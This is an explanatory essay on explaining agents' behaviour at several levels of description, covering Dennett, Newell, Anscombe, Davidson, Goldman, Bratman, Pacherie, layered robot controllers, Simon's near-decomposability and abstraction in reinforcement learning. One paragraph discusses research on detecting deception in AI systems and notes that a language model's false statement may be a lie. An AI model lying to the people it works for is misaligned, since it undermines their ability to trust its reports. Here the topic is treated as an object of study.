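# Explaining an agent's behaviour at several levels: how goals contain subgoals and actions

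## Agents, goals and levels of description

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. People usually explain an agent's behaviour by its goals, which are the conditions it acts to bring about. Most goals have subgoals, which the agent brings about as means to a further goal. Someone who wants to be in Paris by noon has to catch a train. To catch the train they have to reach the station, and to reach the station they have to leave the house. They achieve these subgoals by moving their legs and hands. The same behaviour therefore has many explanations that look correct, from muscle movements to the goal of being in Paris. Philosophers of action, planning researchers and people who study trained neural networks have all asked when such explanations are right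 and how they fit together.

### One delivery at three levels

Suppose a wheeled robot spends ten minutes taking a parcel from a warehouse to a café. This example combines two from computer science. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes such a journey by its routes and, in more detail, by its roads. The robot comes from *Hierarchical Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence. The robot moves at constant speed and can only be told to steer left, steer right or go straight.

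The most detailed record of the ten minutes is a long list of steering commands, with the robot's position and the state of its front touch sensor. Anyone who has the record up to a given moment and knows the rule that produces the commands can predict the path of the wheels, including the swerve around a crate. But the record does not include the café, so predicting whether the parcel will arrive requires working through the commands one at a time until the robot stops.

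A description in terms of roads is shorter and leaves out the crate and the swerve. The robot takes one road to a junction, another road to the next junction, and so on to the café, where it unloads the parcel and collects a signature. One road on the map is closed, and this description lets us predict that the robot will take a different one.

An even shorter description is that the robot takes route A, then route C, then delivers. It leaves out road closures and treats unloading and signing as a single act. At the level of roads, bad weather or an express label rules out any road to one particular junction. At the level of routes, a single property, priority, covers both facts, and a priority parcel may not travel by route B, which runs through that junction. Someone who has never seen the road map can still predict that a priority parcel will reach the café by route C, but not which roads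 it will use. That prediction will be wrong if every road along route C is closed.

Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of which states, actions and events to mention, with finer detail left out. A primitive action is one at the lowest level a given model mentions, so which actions are primitive depends on the model. Taking route A is primitive in a model whose lowest level is routes. One level down, it is a trip along two roads, and below that it is many steering commands. Leaving out the detail is safe only under encapsulation, which means that, given the higher-level state and command, the details of execution don't affect what happens at the higher level.

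The descriptions so far have left out what the robot wants. An intentional description describes an agent in terms of what it wants, believes and is trying to do. Adding goals to a description is different from removing detail, and goals can appear at every level of the delivery. "The parcel went by route A" is coarse but contains no goal, while "The robot is steering left to get clear of the crate" contains a goal and is as detailed as any description above.

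### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it is legitimate to describe something as having goals. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess computer, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a machine's behaviour from its physical condition and the laws of nature. This would always work in principle, but it is impractical for a computer, so people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. As Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers*, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when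 pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. A chess player facing a strong program does this by looking for the best move and expecting the program to play it. The same player could, without contradiction, take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

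Dennett justifies the intentional stance by the success of its predictions. In 1971 he presented the choice of stance as purely pragmatic and declined to say that chess computers really have beliefs. Ten years later he made the much stronger claim that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. How well the stance would work is an objective fact, whether or not an observer chooses to adopt it.

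Dennett himself raised an objection to this. A lectern can be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He answers that these beliefs and desires add no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose them to fit. That seems right, although it makes agency a matter of degree. Dennett accepts this, and attributes a few beliefs with very little content even to a thermostat.

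A harder objection, originally Robert Nozick's, imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so perhaps we do so only because our minds are limited. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But indefinitely many other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who fail to see this have missed a real pattern. Likewise, countless sequences of steering commands would have got the parcel to the café, and a perfect forecast of the actual sequence does not by itself include that fact.

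Predictions from the intentional stance are imprecise. Nobody can use it to predict a trader's exact purchases, though one may be confident that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett regards this lack of detail as a strength, because it lets people chain predictions together when they can't work out the physics.

Philosophers still disagree about how much predictive success proves. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but treats success as evidence that a system is an agent, where Dennett treats it as the definition. List compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. On this view, discoveries about a system's insides could in principle overturn a verdict based on good predictions. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, is closer to Dennett and treats the features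 people ascribe to agents as a form of compression, chosen for its predictive power in a given context. His example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as tubes that correct their own deviation from a set level, with no memory or plan. A developmental biologist models regions of the same organism as small agents whose local goals give rise to a goal of the whole. Hallgren holds that each model predicts well in some settings and that neither is simply wrong.

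### Newell's knowledge level

Computer scientists reached a similar idea from engineering. They already described one machine at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic and programs, each with its own vocabulary and laws. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a further level above these. He called the level of programs the symbol level, which consists of data structures and the processes that work on them. The knowledge level consists only of an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it has a single law, the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. How the machine stores the knowledge does not matter at this level. For example, "the robot knows that the road is closed" is a knowledge-level description, and "the search routine skips every road on the list of closures" is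 a symbol-level description.

Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete. If two open roads lead to the same junction, the principle selects both, so it can't predict which one the robot will take. Conflicts between goals are a worse problem. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open, one hiding a tiger and the other a rival he would marry. Even a full account of what the princess knows and wants doesn't determine her choice. Newell concluded that whole ranges of behaviour have to be described at the symbol level, below the knowledge level.

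Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, and both accounts are limited to one intentional level. Dennett allowed several grades of detail within the design stance, from strategy generators down to transistors, and he mentioned subgoals, but he put all of an agent's goals and subgoals into a single intentional description. Newell was stricter, because at his knowledge level nothing can be built up from smaller agents, and the relations between goals are just more things the agent knows. He did let engineers describe a component of a program as if it had knowledge, as long as they eventually replaced that description with a symbol-level one. The parcel example needs several intentional levels, with goals of delivering the parcel, reaching the next junction and clearing the crate. Each goal has its own states and actions, and each lower goal serves the one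 above it. Predictive success may justify a description at any one of these levels, but it does not yet explain how the descriptions fit together.

### States, policies and rewards

Researchers who build such agents usually write the problem down in a standard form.

- A *state* is the situation as the model describes it, for instance "at junction 2, parcel on board": s ∈ S, where S is the set of all states.
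- A *primitive action* is one of the moves the model provides, such as taking a particular road: a ∈ A.
- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state: π(a | s). "Steer left if the touch sensor is on, otherwise head for the target" is a policy for the textbook robot.
- A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step: r = R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows.
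- A *Markov decision process* puts these together: (S, A, P, R, γ). Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The usual task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If each road gives a reward of −1 and a delivery gives 20, with γ = 1, then a trip of two roads is worth 20 − 2 = 18 and a detour of four roads is worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the best policy takes the detour only when the short way is shut. The reward differs from the goal, because the goal is only for the parcel to be at the café, while the rewards also express a preference for short trips.

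A Markov decision process has one set of states and one set of actions, so the trip by steering commands and the trip by roads are two separate processes, and neither includes a link to the other. Coarse states can also break the Markov condition. If the state is only "on route A", what happens next may depend on a road closure that the state leaves out.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that sets its value from the values of its causes. Let C be 1 if the main road is closed and 0 if open, and let D be 1 if the robot takes the detour. Circumstances outside the model close the road one day in ten, and the robot's rule is D := C.

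An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable from outside to see what depends on it. It overrides that variable's rule and leaves the other rules alone. If someone puts a barrier across the road, the robot takes the detour, so P(D = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 1. If someone forces the robot onto the detour by remote control, the road is no more likely to be closed than on any other day, so P(C = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.1. But if someone merely sees the robot on the detour, the road is certainly closed, so P(C = 1 | D = 1) = 1. Only the interventions show that the closure causes the detour and not the reverse.

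Such a model can also include goals. One can test a goal's effect by changing the robot's destination from outside and watching whether its route changes. List uses this kind of test for mental states. In his sense, a mental state causes an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances.

### Truth, mechanism and usefulness

It is easy to confuse three questions about a higher-level description of an agent's behaviour: whether it describes the behaviour correctly, whether it matches the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and whether it helps the person who hears it.

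Dennett had already distinguished patterns in behaviour from the mechanism that produces them. He argued that people's behaviour shows, beyond serious doubt, a pattern of beliefs and desires. He considered it a further hypothesis that a similar pattern exists inside their brains, and found the reasons for it decent but not overwhelming. In *Hierarchical Control*, the top layer of the robot's controller stores a list of named places still to visit, so "it is heading for the storage room next" corresponds to an entry in memory. A second, hypothetical robot might follow the same tracks using a single trained network that turns position and touch directly into steering. The description would be just as accurate for this robot, but nothing inside it would have to represent the storage room.

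Ordinary behaviour often doesn't show what mechanism produced it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Both explanations predict the whining, but if the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second is probably right. They think language models are even harder to interpret, because models readily take on roles and a prompt can change what a model treats as true. A false sentence in a transcript may be a lie, a line spoken in character or an honest report of an altered belief.

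Which description is useful depends on who is asking. List cites a distinction from research on explainable AI between the user's question of why the system made a particular decision and the developer's question of how the system works. Banihashemi and colleagues propose translating a robot's detailed actions into high-level ones with a client or manager in mind. A café owner whose parcel is late because a road was closed wants to hear about the closure, which the description by routes omits and the list of steering commands makes hard to find. But she might be equally satisfied with a false explanation, such as heavy traffic.

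## One action under many intentional descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe showed how a single stretch of behaviour can have several goals. In her example, a man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war, live in the house with their families. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and that he expects good men to come to power once the leaders are dead. While the man pumps, muscles in his arm contract and relax, the arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

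### The "Why?" series

Many descriptions of what this man is doing are true, and Anscombe wanted to know which of them describe something he is doing intentionally. Her test is to ask him "Why are you doing that?" as a request for his reason for acting. If he can truthfully answer that he wasn't aware he was doing it, the question doesn't apply, and he is not doing it intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as a muscle spasm on the edge of sleep, but it does apply if he answers "for no particular reason". The result depends on the description, because a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

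When someone keeps putting the question to the man at the pump, his answers form a series:

- A: He is moving his arm up and down.
- B: He is working the pump.
- C: He is replenishing the water supply.
- D: He is poisoning the inhabitants.

Asking "Why?" leads from A to B (working the pump), then to C (replenishing the water supply) and D (poisoning the inhabitants). Asking "How?" leads back from D, because the man is poisoning the inhabitants by replenishing their water supply, which he does by working the pump. In Anscombe's account, each description after the first gives an intention of the action as the previous one describes it, and D gives an intention of the action under any of the earlier descriptions. Poisoning the inhabitants is thus the goal, and working the pump and replenishing the supply are subgoals. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, adds that one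 can equally well credit the man with a single intention or with several.

The links between the descriptions depend on what the agent believes. If the man accepted that pumping would not replenish the supply, he could not be pumping in order to replenish it. Nobody goes upstairs to fetch a camera that they know is in the basement. But the belief can be unreasonable. Millgram (2026) points out in *The Intention of Intention* that Anscombe seems to allow that a sufficiently ignorant person could believe a dignitary who claimed to be cancelling an eclipse. The belief can also be false. If the pipe has a hole and the water is running down the hillside, the man is not replenishing anything, though he still intends to. An explanation by goals and subgoals can therefore be right about what someone is trying to do even if it is wrong about what is happening.

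In a later example of Anscombe's, someone puts ink on paper, and in doing so writes something, signs their name, joins a petition and keeps a promise. Nothing further has to happen after the pen stops for the signature to count as joining the petition. Many series of descriptions are like this one in that they are not chains of causes and effects. Millgram therefore takes the general idea to be that the same action gets a new description each time we look at it in a wider context, and treats later effects as one kind of context among several.

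### Where the series stops

The man's action is not intentional under the description "contracting his muscles". When *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, applies the "Why?" test to this description, the man replies that he didn't realise he was contracting them. The lowest-level intentional description of his action is therefore well above the lowest-level physical one.

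Donald Davidson argued in "Agency" (1971, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) that someone who raises an arm intends to do whatever is needed to make the arm go up, and that contracting certain muscles is what is needed. Few people can describe how their fingers move when they tie their shoelaces, but they all know that they are moving them in the way that ties shoelaces. Davidson admitted that such descriptions are usually trivial. They also explain little, because they take all their content from the level above, so nobody could use "whatever ties the laces" to predict how a finger will move.

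Side effects fall outside the series too. Millgram imagines a cook who chops vegetables on a board without knowing it has soap on it, and so gets soap in the salad. The "Why?" question doesn't apply to getting soap in the salad or to casting the shadow on the rockery.

Effects that the agent foresees are harder to classify. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so Anscombe's test excludes the poisoning from the series, although he knew he was doing it. Anscombe did not think people can settle what they intend just by announcing it, and one can look for other evidence. For example, the man is probably pumping for the wages if he would carry on after the poison ran out, and to kill people if he would stop. Ferrero, in *Intention*, finds a similar gap in Davidson's account.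 An electrician flips a switch to test a circuit, foreseeing that the room will light up but not caring whether it does. Davidson does not explicitly settle whether she lights the room intentionally.

A single series may also leave out things the man intends. He might be timing his strokes to click out a tune. The question "Why?" applies to that too, but the answer has nothing to do with the water. His arm movements then belong to two series, and describing them fully requires a branching diagram, like the goal trees that programmers use for software agents.

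The series stops at the top where the man no longer sees how one thing would bring about the next. In Millgram's version, he understands how killing the leaders will change the government, so changing the government is part of what he is doing. He also hopes for a utopia, but he has no working idea of how a new government would produce one, so bringing about utopia is not part of his action, even if it follows.

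Anscombe used the term "desirability characterisation" for a description of what makes the whole action worth doing. Millgram gives the example of someone queuing at an amusement park to get a ticket for the roller coaster, which they want to ride because it is fun. Fun describes what is good about the ride and is not a further goal that the ride helps to achieve. Millgram suggests that the man's hope of utopia works in the same way. If so, a diagram with "have fun" or "reach utopia" as its highest goal mixes two kinds of answer, because the top entry describes what is good about the action and everything below it is something the agent is doing.

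### One action or many

Anscombe held that A to D describe one action. Davidson agreed, and he extended the idea to unintended effects. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Each of these is a true description of what he did, including that he alerted the prowler. Once someone has done one thing intentionally, we can stretch the description of it to include any of its consequences. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Davidson called this the accordion effect.

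The accordion effect requires an intention at the start. An officer who presses a button to order tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button, we wouldn't count him as the agent. The accordion effect therefore covers everything the man brings about, while the "Why?" series includes only what he does for a reason.

Davidson's argument for a single action concerns a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Suppose the killing were a separate act that the movement of her hand caused. Then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, which is absurd, because once she has moved her hand there is nothing left for her to do. In moving her hand she did something that caused his death, and to do that is to kill him. Davidson thought that people resist this conclusion because they mistake a feature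 of the description for a feature of the event. A description may mention the king's death without the death being part of what the queen did. He concluded that all our actions are primitive actions, by which he meant things we don't do by doing something else, and that these are movements of the body. (In this sense, what counts as primitive does not vary from model to model.)

Alvin Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), defended the opposite view, that A to D are four acts. He relied on the principle that if two things are really one, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Three of his cases are:

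- Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. His playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke her.
- John is tense after a quarrel and says "hello" very loudly into the phone. His tension helped cause his saying it loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway.
- Jasper checkmates his opponent by moving his queen. He does not move his queen by checkmating his opponent.

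Goldman concluded that each pair consists of two different acts. An act at one level generates the act above it, and the acts form a tree with a bodily movement at the root. In Ned's case, the tree runs from moving his fingers to playing the piano, then splits into two branches, one for Dolly and one for Molly.

Defenders of the single action can reply that it is odd but true that Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. Goldman objects that nobody has explained the oddity without first assuming that there is only one act. Defenders can also say that "by" does not express a relation between acts, or that whether a "by" statement is true depends on how we describe the acts. Goldman knows of no convincing evidence for this, but the position is not unreasonable, and Davidson held in general that explanations, unlike causes, depend on descriptions. The legal philosopher Michael Moore complained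 that Goldman's view makes even the laziest of us very busy. Goldman answered that how busy people are depends on their effort, not on the number of their acts.

Goldman's best evidence comes from the law, which seems to need both ways of counting. Someone who kills two people with one shot has committed two offences. But a person who throws one punch should not receive separate punishments for battery and aggravated battery. Goldman can get the smaller count by treating everything that grows from one root as a unit. The ease of that translation suggests that little in the explanation of behaviour depends on who is right. Both sides accept the same order of descriptions, and both accept that "by" runs in only one direction. The phone call is instructive on either view, because "Why did he say hello?" and "Why did he say it so loudly?" have different answers. (*Agents and their actions* rejects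 an assumption that Davidson made throughout, that actions are events.)

### When does the poisoning happen?

Anscombe herself asked when the man poisons the inhabitants, which is awkward to answer because the poison works slowly. In Davidson's version, someone poisons a spaceship's water tank while it is on Earth, and the traveller drinks from the tank on Mars and dies. If the killing is the same action as pouring the poison, the killer killed the traveller long before the traveller died. As Judith Thomson argued, it sounds wrong to say that a victim died several hours after someone killed him. But if the killing lasts until the victim's death, a poisoner who dies first is still killing her victim after her own death, which sounds worse.

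Davidson at first accepted this conclusion and tried to explain why it sounds strange. We don't usually describe an act as a killing until somebody has died, but the act doesn't change when that description becomes available, just as a dead man doesn't change when he becomes a grandfather.

By 1985 he had a better answer. Suppose Arthur puts a time bomb on an aeroplane, and the bomb later explodes. "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" means that Arthur did something that caused its destruction, so the sentence involves two events, what he did and the destruction. A full answer to when he destroyed the aeroplane gives the times of both, but Arthur acted only when he placed the bomb. Likewise, the man at the pump has finished acting when he stops pumping, although the inhabitants die some time later.

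Philosophers have often used the problem of time to argue that there are many acts, since two things that last for different periods can't be identical. Goldman had made this argument himself, but in 1994 he conceded it was plausible that the causing of a death takes place when the killer moves. He said that someone who believes there are many acts can accept this, because two distinct acts can happen at the same time. The timing of the poisoning therefore doesn't decide how many acts there are.

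### Whether the order is in the action or in the mind

Anscombe held that the man's intention is the order A to D itself, which is already there in what he is doing. She argued that if the intention were something extra that accompanied the action and made it intentional, nothing would tie it to his movements, and any movements could be intentional under any description. Millgram illustrates this absurd result with the example that chopping vegetables in one's kitchen could turn out to be part of one's commute.

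Millgram, who is otherwise sympathetic, finds this argument unconvincing as it stands. Those who think intentions are mental states think that an intention directs the action, so they don't regard it as a label that can be attached to anything. A state that directs the chopping of vegetables has to fit the knife, the board and what the cook has done so far. Speaks makes the related point that if a wave is intentional because an intention to greet someone caused it, then what the intention is about already connects the wave to the right description.

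Millgram defends Anscombe by arguing that her argument works only together with the pump example. Once we have seen the order in the action, mental states could at most implement it, and he thinks a philosopher, unlike a cognitive scientist, need not care how. This is a fair account of what makes the descriptions correct, but it leaves the mechanism unexplained and barely addresses intentions that never lead to action. Ferrero reports Davidson's example of someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it, so there is no action for the order to belong to. Davidson had once denied that intentions are separate mental states, and cases like this helped change his mind.

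Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), developed the view that intentions are mental states that make up plans. These plans are partial, because people settle on a goal and leave most of the details for later. They are also nested, because a plan for a goal contains plans for the means. The man might decide on Monday to poison the inhabitants through their water supply and not decide until Thursday when to pump. In the meantime he has to solve problems the plan raises, such as how to get to the pump, and reject options that conflict with it, such as leaving the country on Wednesday. Bratman argued that creatures with limited time need plans like these because they can't work everything out again at each moment.

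On Bratman's view, the levels are nested before the man touches the pump, and one can change without the others. If he discovers the hole in the pipe, he can mend it, carry the water in a bucket or put poison in the milk, and still keep his goal. Anscombe's series describes whichever of these he does. Bratman's theory also explains why he looks for another way, which seems to me a clear advantage when we want to know what produces the behaviour.

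Both accounts start from human beings who can give reasons. As Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out, starting there makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Her own earlier theory, in *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008), extends the layers downwards by distinguishing three kinds of intention, each of which helps to cause and control the action:

- A *distal intention* is a plan that someone forms ahead of time, such as the man's decision to poison the inhabitants.
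- A *proximal intention* fits the plan to the present situation. It starts the action and guides it, as when he decides to pump now, with this handle.
- A *motor intention* sets the details of the movement, such as the force of his grip, and corrects them within fractions of a second, mostly without his awareness.

Pacherie's three layers do not correspond to steps in Anscombe's series. Working the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants could all be parts of one distal intention, because the layers differ in how far ahead they extend and how much detail they contain. The two accounts also differ on which movements involve intention. If the handle slips and the man's grip tightens before he notices, he has no answer to "Why did you do that?", so by Anscombe's test he didn't do it intentionally. For Pacherie, a motor intention was controlling his hand.

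## Layered controllers and what each layer hides

In Pacherie's account, motor intentions correct a person's grip within fractions of a second, while someone can hold a distal intention for days before acting on it. Engineers face the same difference in speed when they build robots, and many handle it by dividing the control program into layers. Anyone can read what each layer stores and passes on, which makes these robots useful for studying when a description in terms of goals can safely leave out the movements.

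### One command and its result

In *Hierarchical Control*, Poole and Mackworth control a robot with a stack of controllers. They reject the simpler design, in which one program builds a full description of the world and another reasons from it to every movement, because reasoning about distant goals is too slow for dodging obstacles. Each layer of the stack treats everything below it as a virtual body, which accepts a few commands and returns a few percepts, or reports of what has happened. Lower layers run much faster and look less far ahead. The second edition adds that lower layers often work with continuous quantities, such as the angle of a coffee pot, while higher layers often need only a few distinct values, such as whether the cup is empty, partly full or full.

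Each layer has its own memory, S. It receives percepts from below, Pₗ, and commands from above, Cₕ, and computes three functions from them:

- *remember*: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → S updates the layer's memory.
- *command*: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Cₗ produces a command for the layer below.
- *tell*: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Pₕ produces a percept for the layer above.

The textbook's delivery robot has three layers. Suppose the next place on its list is the storage room.

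1. The top layer looks up the coordinates of the storage room and sends them to the middle layer, with a limit of 200 steps.
2. The middle layer stores the coordinates and the limit. If the touch sensor is on, it sends the command to steer left. Otherwise it sends "straight" if the target is within about 11 degrees of straight ahead, and "left" or "right" if it isn't.
3. The bottom layer turns the wheels and returns the robot's position, its direction and the state of the touch sensor.
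4. The middle layer takes one off the number of steps remaining and chooses again. It stops when the robot is close enough to the target or the steps run out.
5. The middle layer reports whether the robot has arrived. The top layer deletes the storage room from its list and sends the coordinates of the next place.

Only the top layer uses the name "storage room", and it receives no information about the obstacles. For up to 200 steering decisions made below it, the top layer sends one command and receives one yes-or-no answer.

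This works badly when the robot doesn't arrive. In Poole and Mackworth's code, the top layer deletes the storage room from the list whether the answer is yes or no. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* notes in its exercises that the robot's obstacle avoidance can easily get it stuck, and asks readers to find an obstacle that makes it crash or loop. If the robot loops for 200 steps, it sets off for the next place, and anyone relying on the list would wrongly conclude that it had been to the storage room. The top layer could try again when the answer is no, but it still couldn't predict the failure, because that depends on the obstacle's shape, which the top layer can't represent.

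### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon asked what kinds of system we can describe by their parts in this way. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours each room is at nearly the same temperature throughout, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

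To see why, take two rooms with two cubicles each. Suppose a cubicle warms by 1 degree an hour for each degree by which its neighbour in the same room is hotter. One cubicle in each room also touches the wall between the rooms, and warming through that wall is 100 times slower. Temperature differences within a room then halve about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms halves about every 69 hours. So in the first hour, one can study each room as if the other didn't exist. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, because each room affects the other almost entirely through its average temperature. Simon's general claim was that the parts behave almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

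Simon wrote the rates of heat flow as a matrix with a row and a column for each cubicle. The large numbers lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is at most a small bound, ε. Very few conceivable systems have a matrix like this, and the smaller ε is, the fewer there are. He still thought such systems were common in nature, because complex things form much faster from stable parts. An economy fits the pattern less well, because consumption has strong links to most industries.

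A similar independence explains why subgoals save so much work. In another of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so finding the combination by trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. Setting each dial correctly is then a subgoal. The saving depends on the click, which shows that the burglar has achieved the subgoal, and on the next dial not undoing it. In the delivery robot, "arrived" serves the same purpose as the click.

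*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 account leaves out non-linear systems, where small differences in starting conditions can grow into large differences in outcome. The influence of one part is then hard to separate from that of another, however weak the links between them. The objection is fair, because differences in the building always shrink, while those in the delivery robot can briefly grow. A centimetre's difference in position can determine whether the robot's touch sensor hits a crate, and so whether it swerves. But the middle layer keeps steering back towards the target, so the robot usually reaches the same place either way. This feedback makes the differences die out, much as thin partitions do in the building, unless the robot gets stuck.

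### Encapsulation

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts of a system affect each other. Encapsulation concerns what one can predict from a coarse description. Let x be the detailed state, and let f be the function that assigns each detailed state to its abstract state, so that z = f(x). Let g be a command from above, and let z′ be the abstract state when the command ends. Encapsulation holds if, for every z, g and z′,

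P(z′ | x, g) is the same for every x with f(x) = z.

Mathematicians call this condition lumpability, because it lets us lump detailed states together without making any prediction worse. Two detailed states in the same group can lead to different detailed states, as long as they give each abstract outcome the same total probability. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same condition for single actions and also requires states in a group to bring the same rewards.

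For example, suppose a district contains a main road and a side road, the abstract state records only which district the robot is in, and the command is "go to the next district". If the robot has a 0.9 chance of getting there from either road, encapsulation holds, and someone without a street map can still make the best possible prediction.

Now suppose roadworks reduce the chance from the side road to 0.5. The abstract state is the same on both roads, but P(next district | main road, g) = 0.9 and P(next district | side road, g) = 0.5. No single number is right for "in this district". One can still calculate an average by giving each detailed state a weight, as Abel does:

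P(z′ | z, g) = Σ w(x) P(z′ | x, g), where the sum runs over every x with f(x) = z and the weights add up to 1.

If the robot is on each road half the time, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it is on the main road nine times in ten, this gives 0.86. The abstract prediction therefore depends on how often the robot uses each road, so a change to the steering program could make it wrong even if the description by districts stayed the same.

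The average is also wrong after a failure. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on either road, tries to leave the district, fails and stays where it is. Failure is five times as likely on the side road, so the chance that the robot is there rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Its chance of success on a second attempt is 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.5, or about 0.57. The chance was 0.7 on the first attempt, with the same abstract state and command, so the description by districts no longer has the Markov property.

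The designer can repair this in at least two ways. One is to split the district into two abstract states, which makes the description longer. Another is to change the lower layer so that it always returns to the main road before leaving the district. If it can do that reliably, the short description becomes correct again.

Whether encapsulation holds depends on how we group all the states, so we can't judge one group alone. Abel imagines an agent in a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. If we ignore the agent's sideways position everywhere, we can predict its progress towards the exit perfectly. But if we merge the cells of only one row and keep every other cell separate, we can't predict which cell the agent will enter when it moves forward from that row, because that depends on the sideways position we discarded. Moving forward is still the best action from every cell in the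 merged row. A coarse description can be good enough to choose actions, or to explain why the agent keeps going forward, even when its predictions about the next state are wrong.

### Approximate encapsulation

The chances from two real roads will rarely be exactly equal, so researchers allow a tolerance, ε. Abel reports that Dean and Givan, for example, grouped states whose rewards and transition probabilities differed by no more than ε. With a tolerance, there may be no natural place to draw the boundaries between groups. If three roads have chances of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 and ε is 0.02, the middle road could be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't be grouped together. Sorting the numbers into fixed bands avoids this ambiguity, but it separates some roads that are almost the same.

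Small errors also add up across chained predictions. If a model's probability for any set of outcomes is off by at most ε at each step, its prediction for k steps ahead is off by at most kε. Suppose the robot has to cross ten districts and has a 0.88 chance of crossing each one, but our model uses 0.90. We predict a probability of 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, that it will complete the trip, while the true figure is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. The error has grown from 0.02 to 0.07, which is still below the limit of 0.2. A top layer that receives a percept after each district can start a new prediction from there, so its errors build up over fewer steps.

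Errors in describing states can also lead an agent to choose worse actions. One of the results that Abel lists is for an agent that treats two states as the same if, for every action, the total reward it could expect after taking that action and acting perfectly from then on differs by at most ε. The reward it loses by doing so is at most

2εR_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward for one step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Let ε be 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible total of 10. If γ is 0.99, the formula allows a loss of 200 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But the same tolerance that is safe for an agent with a short horizon may not be safe for one that cares about the distant future.

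### Brooks's subsumption architecture

Not every layered robot works by passing goals down. In the mid-1980s, as Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and carrying out plans. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed an alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), which he called the subsumption architecture. Each of his layers adds a new kind of behaviour to a robot that already works without it:

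- *Level 0* avoids contact. It treats every object that the sonar detects as a repelling force, and moves the robot away when the total force is large enough. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
- *Level 1* makes the robot wander. It picks a new direction every ten seconds or so and combines it with the repelling forces.
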